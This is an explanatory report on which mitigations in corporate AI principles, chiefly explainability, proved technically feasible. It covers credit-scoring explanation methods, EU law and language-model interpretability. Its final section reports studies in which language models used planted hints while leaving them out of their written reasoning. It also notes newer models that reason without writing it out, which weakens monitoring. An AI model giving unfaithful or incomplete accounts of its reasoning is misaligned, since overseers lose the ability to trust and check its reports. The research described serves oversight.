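# Which mitigations promised in corporate AI principles proved technically feasible

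## What the principles promised and how to judge feasibility

Corporate AI principles are public documents in which a company says how it will build and use artificial intelligence. Google, IBM, the business-software maker SAP and the telephone company Deutsche Telekom all published theirs in 2018. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 guidelines from companies, governments, universities and civil society groups in 37 countries. Of these, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018, the busiest year. The researchers suggest that a run of scandals helped set off the boom. In 2016 journalists reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the Cambridge Analytica affair revealed that political advertisers had profiled people using personal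 data taken without consent.

The companies responded by promising mitigations, meaning technical or procedural measures to reduce a harm from an AI system. They said they would explain decisions, avoid unfair bias, protect personal data, document their systems and keep people in charge. In 2023 several companies also promised to label what their systems generate. Researchers have had years to test the techniques behind these promises, so there is evidence about which promises engineers could keep.

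Nearly all of the promises concern models. A model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted until the function gives useful outputs. The examples that guide the adjustment are called training data. A bank might train a model on records of past loans to estimate an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history. No programmer writes the rule that produces the estimate, so explaining a decision or checking it for bias takes special techniques.

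The companies that wrote AI principles in 2018 mostly had decision systems in mind. The foreword to Deutsche Telekom's principles mentions mortgages, medicine, crime prevention and web search. The best-known AI products today are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Promises made about loan decisions now have to hold for language models too.

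### Firm and soft wording

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's principles on June 7, 2018. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but the individual commitments are worded more loosely. On unfair bias, the company "will seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", and it warns that telling fair biases from unfair ones is not always simple. It promises "relevant" explanations and "appropriate" human direction and control, and says that it will "encourage" designs with privacy safeguards. A day later, a critic complained in The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) of "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". The complaint is fair. The loose wording also means that no experiment can show a promise to "seek" something was impossible, because the company keeps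 that promise by trying.

IBM had taken a much harder line in January. In the World Economic Forum's *We need a new era of data responsibility* (2018), written for the Davos meeting, its chief executive Ginni Rometty said that companies must give the reasons behind their algorithms' decisions, and that if they cannot, "their products shouldn't be on the market". She made explanation a condition of sale, without a qualifier such as "seek to". Google may have differed from IBM in opinion as well as wording. CIO Australia's *Unexplainable algos?* noted at the time that Google had questioned the value of explainable AI, arguing that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions either.

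Even IBM's demand changes from one text to the next. IBM's *Explainability*, a page of advice for designers, quotes the company's policy that firms must be able to explain "what went into their algorithm's recommendations". That is a smaller task than explaining why the algorithm decided as it did. A lender could list every input to a credit score without explaining why it refused the applicant. IBM concedes on the same page that users may not have access to the full decision process in some settings, such as investment algorithms. Later, IBM (2023) asked for explanations only from systems "with potentially significant implications for individuals". Its principles page still includes the unqualified statement that new technology "must be transparent and explainable".

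Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI* is the boldest of the four texts. The company asks readers to take each of its nine guidelines as "a statement and a promise". The foreword says that Deutsche Telekom expects algorithms for interpretation and decision making "to be flawless (bias free) and tested beforehand". Elsewhere, the company promises to prevent "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody can follow, and to keep a kill switch that can stop its AI systems at any time.

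SAP promised less in its principle on bias than the heading, "We enable businesses beyond bias", suggests. Under that heading, SAP requires its technical teams to understand the data quality that a problem demands, seeks more diverse teams, and says that "we are investigating new technical methods for mitigating biases". The heading therefore presents as achieved something SAP was still researching. SAP also qualified its commitments when it turned the principles into binding internal rules. Its *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022) states that training data should be "as free as possible" from historic and social biases, and that SAP owes a clear explanation of automated decisions "as far as is practical". The slogan was still one of seven principles in the company's ethics handbook in January 2024 (SAP, 2024). The current list has ten principles, adapted from a UNESCO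 recommendation, and the heading on bias is now "Fairness and non-discrimination" (SAP, 2026).

### Who promised the strong versions

Some companies' AI principles made absolute promises, such as explaining every decision or keeping every dataset free of bias, while others promised less. Critics often judge the technology against the absolute versions, though for a few mitigations those versions came from somewhere other than the companies.

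Explainability is the mitigation that companies promised most clearly. IBM said AI systems must be explainable to be on the market, and Deutsche Telekom promised to prevent black boxes. Testing whether engineers can explain a model's decisions therefore checks a promise that large companies made in public.

IBM's promise on fairness is less clear. The company was firm about explanations but more careful about bias, writing in its principles that "bias can never be fully eliminated" and that its work on the problem would never be complete. Its product claims went further. AIwire (2018) reported IBM's claim that a new platform "can detect and address bias across the spectrum of AI applications" while those applications were running. In a submission to the UK's competition authority, IBM described a product that "automatically eliminates bias", but a few lines later it said that the product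 alerts staff to a potential bias so that they can respond, which is useful but much more limited.

None of the four companies promised "bias-free data" in those words. The closest wording is in Deutsche Telekom's foreword, but it refers to algorithms. The company says it will remove "inappropriate data to avoid bias" and so reduce unsuitable decisions to a minimum, which allows for some to remain. There is therefore little evidence that companies promised perfectly clean data, and "bias-free data" is usually a paraphrase of a weaker commitment.

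The privacy promises of 2018 are mostly legal and organisational. IBM promised not to use client data without the client's agreement, and Deutsche Telekom promised never to process private data without legal permission. SAP said it was researching new privacy-enhancing methods with universities. None of the four companies promised that a finished model would reveal nothing about the people in its training data, although much of the later technical work is about that.

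Google promised "appropriate" human control, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom made absolute statements. SAP wrote that its customers and users "are, and will always remain, in control" of how they deploy its products, and Deutsche Telekom promised a kill switch.

Two mitigations, ledgers and watermarks, are missing from the 2018 texts. A ledger is an append-only record in which later changes to earlier entries can be detected. Deutsche Telekom promised "fully documented" systems, and IBM advised design teams to keep a record of an AI's decision processes, but such records need not be tamper-evident. Proposals to put AI data and decisions on ledgers come mostly from product announcements and research papers, so their failures do not count as broken principles. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated content that a detector can recognise. Watermarking became a corporate promise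 in 2023, when AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House.

### What researchers found when they compared the documents

Four companies are a small and selective sample. The best-known wider survey, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covers 84 sets of AI guidelines issued up to April 2019. Private companies issued 19 of them, more than any other kind of organisation. The five most common principles were transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

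Those counts show less agreement than they seem to. The researchers grouped explainability, disclosure and plain communication under transparency, so 73 is not the number of promises to explain individual decisions. They also found wide differences in what each principle meant and how it should be carried out. Mitigations that are each feasible alone can also be hard to deliver together. Larger and more varied datasets may help to reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

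Jobin and colleagues also found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits to achieve transparency, while technical solutions were suggested mostly by the private sector. Companies' promises thus tended to depend on engineering, which can fail in ways that audits do not.

Of the documents Corrêa and colleagues sampled, 96% set out norms or recommendations, but only 27% offered practical means of implementing them. The researchers counted self-assessment questionnaires as practical means, alongside software for reducing bias, so the share with working code must be lower. About 98% of the documents relied on guidance without legal force. According to Corrêa and colleagues, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), an earlier review of about twenty prominent guidelines, found that 9% proposed technical ways to implement their principles. Both samples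 include documents from governments and charities as well as companies, so neither the 27% nor the 9% measures corporate conduct.

*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) found 121 implementations of AI principles. Of these, 61 were themselves documents (guidelines, laws, standards or governance schemes), 28 were software, and the rest were assessments, checklists and training courses. The paper concluded that effective tools and practical training were both lacking.

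Corrêa and colleagues guess that transparency became the favourite promise because interpretability was already an established research area with some solid techniques, and it is easier to show concern about a problem when one has some idea how to start solving it. If they are right, companies chose what to promise partly based on what looked feasible.

### Two readings and four grades

Whether a promise was feasible depends on what the company committed to. On the strong reading, it committed to exactly what it wrote, so "bias free" means no bias in any system by any reasonable measure. On the weak reading, it committed to a measurable improvement under stated conditions, such as a smaller gap between two groups' error rates on a given dataset. Much of the dispute over AI principles arises because critics hold companies to the strong reading while companies defend themselves on the weak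 one.

Four separate findings are possible about any promise, and they serve here as feasibility grades:

- Ruled out as stated: a proof, or a plain fact about how the technology works, shows that nobody can keep the promise on the strong reading.
- Works under test conditions: researchers have made the technique do its job in an experiment, on data and against opponents of their own choosing.
- Works in deployed products: the technique does its job in a system that people actually use, at a cost that its operator accepts.
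- Can be checked by outsiders: someone who does not work for the company, and does not have to trust it, can find out whether the technique is in place and working.

The grades do not form a single scale, because a promise can be impossible as stated while a weaker version of it is in daily use in products, and a technique can work in a product without anyone outside the company being able to tell that it works.

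Deutsche Telekom's promise of a kill switch shows how these grades apply. Suppose the system is a customer-service chatbot on the company's own servers. Engineers can rehearse a shutdown, so the promise is feasible under test conditions. If operators can take the live chatbot offline within minutes, it is also feasible in a deployed product. Customers cannot confirm any of this unless the company lets an inspector in. If the company instead releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot stop the copies on other people's machines. A promise to stop that model "at any time" is therefore ruled out as stated.

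### From promise to legal duty

Several of the promises have since become law in the European Union. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit, must examine their training data for bias, keep automatic logs, give users the information they need to interpret the output, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark AI-generated content.

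The legislators mostly wrote the weak reading into the law. Training data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", which is close to SAP's internal wording of 2022 and much weaker than "bias free". That requirement still needs a threshold for compliance, which the EU left largely to technical standards. A standard specifies which test to run and what result is good enough, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the law.

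The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. In 2026 the EU postponed them through a package called the Digital Omnibus, largely because the standards were not ready. The duties now start in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay is weak evidence about the techniques themselves, since a method can work long before a committee agrees on how to measure it. It is better evidence about outside checking, because eight years after companies began making these promises, Europe still lacked agreed tests that a provider could use to show a regulator it had kept them.

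## Explaining individual decisions by scoring and classification models

In January 2018, IBM said that companies should explain their algorithms' decisions or keep the products off the market. Researchers had recently published three general techniques for explaining such decisions: LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Engineers apply them to scoring models, which turn facts about a case into a number such as a loan applicant's risk of default, and to classification models, which sort cases into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud". In their basic form, all three techniques explain a finished model by changing its inputs and observing its output, so nobody has to understand its parameters.

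### How the techniques work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. To explain one loan refusal, the software runs the model on thousands of altered copies of the application and records the scores. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs, such as income, to those scores, counting the copies closest to the real application most. The explanation consists of the weight on each input in that sum.

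LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier turned out to rely on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class. They also note that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully.

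SHAP produces a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a share of the credit for the output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants for risk from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone above 80. One applicant, with a low income and large debts, scores 90. Without either fact, the model's best estimate would be 50, the average score of all past applicants. With only the income it would give 70, and with only the debts it would give 60.

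Income's share of the rise from 50 to 90 depends on the order in which the two facts are added. If income comes first, it adds 20 points (50 to 70) and debt then adds 20 more. If debt comes first, it adds 10 points (50 to 60) and income then adds 30. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so income gets (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points and debt gets (20 + 10) / 2 = 15, which add up to the full 40.

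For d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S) is the model's expected score when it knows only the features in S. Twenty features already give more than a million sets, so in practice software estimates the shares from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. The proof takes for granted, however, what it means for the model not to know something. In the example, "not knowing" meant averaging over all past applicants. The bank could just as reasonably compare the applicant with people who asked for small loans, who on average earn less and owe less:

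| What the model knows | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: small-loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 50 | 60 |
| Income only | 70 | 66 |
| Debt only | 60 | 80 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |
| **Share for income** | **25** | **8** |
| **Share for debt** | **15** | **22** |

The main reason for the refusal is income in the first column and debt in the second, although the model, the applicant and the score are the same, and neither column is a mistake. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley attribution that differ only in how they treat missing features, and none was best on every measure.

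Counterfactual explanations drop the idea of shares. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the bank would have made the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, the computer holds the model f fixed and looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

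λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, y′ is the desired score and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The search raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target.

A counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a plain distance measure gave the absurd result that the student would need a grade average of 8.4 to get an average prediction. When they scaled each feature by its typical spread, the answer became an exam score of 34.9 with grades unchanged. For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model was using race. A counterfactual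 that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model wasn't using it, since a counterfactual describes only some of what the decision depended on.

Anyone who can run the model can confirm a counterfactual by entering the altered application. Feature attributions have no such simple check.

### What the tests found

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding plausible. Faithfulness is hard to score because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, no correct attribution exists to compare against.

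In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for explanations that could not be faithful among saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise. A faithful map should look very different after either treatment.

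Replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones changed the maps from plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and those from a method called GradCAM. It barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. People had found them convincing because the outlines fell on the right objects.

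*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this verdict. It used images containing several objects and trained each model to recognise only one of them. On that task Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The paper disputes which methods fail the test but does not question the principle behind it, that a map must depend on the model it explains.

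Methods that pass such tests can still contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

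Agreement between explanation methods varied on images. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches of a photograph, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between two methods that score single pixels was 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers they either relied on a rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or did not know.

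Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a Shapley value measures an input's share of the difference between the model's output and a baseline. A company that promises "an explanation" can therefore choose among several that conflict, and the customer will see only one.

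### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear have a limit that better software cannot remove. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the output and the baseline, as shares of 25 and 15 do for an output of 90 and a baseline of 50. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

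These shares compare an applicant with the average applicant, who may earn far more. People often read them as advice, but even if low income added 25 points of risk, a slightly higher income would not necessarily lower the score. The model might even raise the risk score for the next £1,000 of income before lowering it at higher incomes.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the small range that the user cares about, which is nearly always true. The models under consideration must also be flexible enough to bend in one place without changing in another, and neural networks of moderate size are. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one can then fix any behaviour near the applicant and bend the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any value at all. Two models that respond to a pay rise in opposite ways can therefore give identical shares. For any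 rule that a user might apply to the shares,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of being right when a statement about the model is false and when it is true. A coin toss does equally well.

This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

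Much remains possible despite the theorem. All the common methods describe a linear model correctly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Shapley values remain correct as shares of the distance from a baseline. Most importantly, someone with access to the model can test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. A bank could do that many runs on a credit model. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach does not extend to every pixel in a photograph.

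*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions whose features are correlated, as income and debt usually are. To avoid the problem, it proposes giving credit to groups of features.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, judge cases with and without Shapley attributions in 3,735 reviews. None of the eight versions of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds that a reviewer would report greater confidence by about half. Common automatic measures of explanation quality also failed to predict which explanations people found clear. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that has little to gain from such a result. The experiments were too short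 to show whether analysts learn to use explanations better over time.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations written in ordinary sentences. The explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lack of attention may be part of the reason. In the experiments reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants spent very little time on the explanations, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought.

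Explanations have been more helpful to people judging a model than to people judging an individual case. In the 2016 LIME experiments, non-experts used explanations to identify which of two classifiers would work better on new data, and to improve a bad classifier by removing misleading words. The evidence therefore supports using explanations to find faults in a model more than to safeguard individual decisions.

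### Models that need no separate explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that companies should use models people can read, instead of building models nobody understands and then trying to explain them. For example, a scorecard might add 30 points of risk for an income under £25,000 and 20 points for debts over £10,000. The explanation is the scorecard itself, so it cannot misrepresent how the score was calculated. Simple sums like this are also the case in which the common attribution methods all work.

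Krishna and colleagues note that deep networks are often more accurate than readable models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counters that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most people who use one never tried to build a readable alternative. A lender can test whether it needs one by building both a black box and a readable scorecard and comparing their errors. If the scorecard does as well, the case for the black box is weak.

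A better objection is that Rudin's advice suits only data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as income. Image and language models combine thousands of pixels or word fragments, which have no such meaning individually. Rudin lists computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes, and there has been progress. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, and these changed greatly under the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. But the maps show only which parts of a picture counted, not how the model used them, and language models are even further from being as readable as a scorecard.

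### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this did not give people a binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

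A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated score from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. A formula or a description of every step does not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

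The court also suggested that an adequate explanation might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Existing methods can produce such an explanation for any scoring model the agency can run, provided they use the model that made the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk systems. They must explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions that a person made using the system's output, which fall outside the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions. Describing the system's role requires honest record-keeping more than any explanation technique. Explaining the main elements is harder because someone has to rank them.

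American lenders have faced the ranking problem for decades, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes notices with at most four reasons, such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy". The rules forbid leaving out any principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that if faithfulness were optional, a lender that had turned someone down over a protected characteristic, such as race, could give an innocuous reason instead.

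*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes choosing the reasons by Shapley value, measured from a single reference applicant, or baseline. The calculation uses the lender's real model, which is an advantage over LIME, whose weighted sum only approximates that model. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that explanations from "approximate models" might not be accurate enough to satisfy the law, as *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports. However, Shapley values depend on the baseline. With the two features in the loan example, the bank can list both, and the baseline affects only their order. With fifty features and four places on the notice, the choice of baseline can change which reasons are left out. Researchers cannot settle that choice, because the law does not say with whom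 the applicant should be compared.

### Grading the promise

The strong reading of the promise requires a company to explain every decision completely and faithfully, whatever model it uses. This was always feasible for scoring models built on a modest number of meaningful features, because the company could use a readable model. IBM's explain-or-withdraw rule was therefore a demanding but workable policy for credit scoring. For complex models, nobody has shown how to give a complete explanation that a person could follow. The only claim ruled out as stated is the narrower one that SHAP and similar attributions reliably show how such a model would respond to a change in its inputs.

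On the weak reading, a company has to give an accurate and useful partial account of a decision, such as a counterfactual. This works in tests for scoring models, but much less well for images. It also works in deployed products to the extent that lenders routinely send applicants reasons for refusal, although critics quoted in *Five policy uses* say applicants can rarely act on these reasons.

Outside checking gets the lowest grade because an applicant cannot run the bank's model, and so cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to it or merely convenient. The Austrian customer had to go through a regulator and three courts. The first court ruled in her favour in 2019, but more than five years later judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

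## Explaining what language models do

A credit score is one number calculated from a few named facts. Suppose a bank instead gives a language model a small company's 30-page loan application and asks for a recommendation. The file contains accounts, letters and a note from a colleague who thinks the bank should decline. The model writes a 400-word reply that ends by advising the bank to decline. IBM's 2018 rule would require someone to give the reasons for that advice.

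The explanation methods that work on scoring models need a short list of inputs and a single output. The loan file comes to perhaps 15,000 tokens, far too many inputs for anyone to calculate exact Shapley values. Deleting one token can also reverse a sentence's meaning or leave garbled text unlike anything in the training data.

The output is just as hard to explain, because the model calculates new probabilities for every token it writes. Software can estimate how much each earlier word contributed to the word "decline", but the model could have given the same advice in other words, such as "I would be cautious". A large model's billions of parameters don't help either, because nobody can read a rule from them. Researchers have therefore tried using the reasons the model writes and examining its internal activity as it runs.

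### The model's own account

Most leading models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the loan, this might discuss cash flow and then existing debts. Like feature attributions, the reasoning may sound plausible without being faithful. The mechanisms that produce an answer are hard to observe, so researchers usually look for behaviour that would not occur if the reasoning were faithful, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

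In the standard test of whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches its answer to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. If hints switch 40 answers out of 100, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness score is 25%, before correcting for answers that would have switched by chance.

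*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, on models that are now obsolete, as showing that models can use a chain of thought to rationalise answers that come from superficial cues in the prompt. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so at least some of the written steps were unnecessary.

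Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the hint test on newer models trained to reason at length in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. On potentially harmful prompts, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Disclosure was also rarer on harder questions.

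Anthropic later wrote in the safety reports for several new models that the test no longer worked, because the models had mostly stopped using the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 rerun on thirty models, found that this was wrong. The newer Claude models still followed hints, though less often than the old ones. In one version of the test, a black square marked the suggested option in ten worked examples and in the real question. When the square marked a wrong option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to it on 24% of the questions. An automated research system built at Redwood Research ran the experiments, and the human author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

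All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the method. A model given a correct hint may find a sound argument that no longer needs the hint, and the test then counts its reasoning as unfaithful. The gap shrank to about 21 points when any mention of the hint counted as enough, and to 19 points in a separate check that removed questions the models sometimes solved unaided. The remaining gap is a problem for judging a model's reasons by whether its answers are right, because the models' accounts were less complete when the hinted answer was correct.

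The percentages are much less reliable than the pattern, because they depend heavily on which language model judges whether each chain of thought really relies on the hint. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the rerun found DeepSeek-R1 far more faithful than Anthropic had reported. With the older Claude 3 Opus, the score was close to Anthropic's. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve open-weight models and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, as *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports. The difference between those figures and the 25% and 39% of 2025 does not show that models have improved.

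*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can indeed leave something out and still describe real steps. But that doesn't help the loan applicant much if the colleague's note changed the recommendation, because an accurate paragraph about cash flow would leave out the reason that mattered. Some accounts are also false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hint while using it to answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions with no planted hints.

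Low faithfulness is partly a result of what companies choose to reward when they train models. In Young's experiments, a model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left accuracy unchanged. Such training does not reward the model for writing an honest account.

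The newest models' reasoning may be harder to follow. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model can do this, its chain of thought can be tidy but irrelevant to how it reached its answer. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

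### Reading the model's internals

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the text, so they might show what the model is doing with the loan file. The simplest hope was that each position in the list, or neuron, would stand for one concept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some neurons in language models did, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

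A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It approximates the activations x at one layer as a sum of fixed patterns:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each pattern d is a feature, each f (zero or more) is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term keeps the approximation close to the real activations. The second penalises feature strengths above zero, so only a handful of the available features describe any one token. People or another AI system then name each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. Some features are subtle, such as one for hedging or hesitating. Researchers can check a name by changing the feature's strength. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

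The weak point is coverage, because the features leave out much of what a model uses. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the search had found at most about 3% of them. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), when researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the approximation from one of the best autoencoders of the time, the language model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

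An attribution graph links features into a chain of causes for one particular output. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. These graphs can also expose causes that the model's answer leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that this outweighed the tool's result.

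That does explain the output, and better than the model's own account did, but it covers only one answer to one sum. In 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

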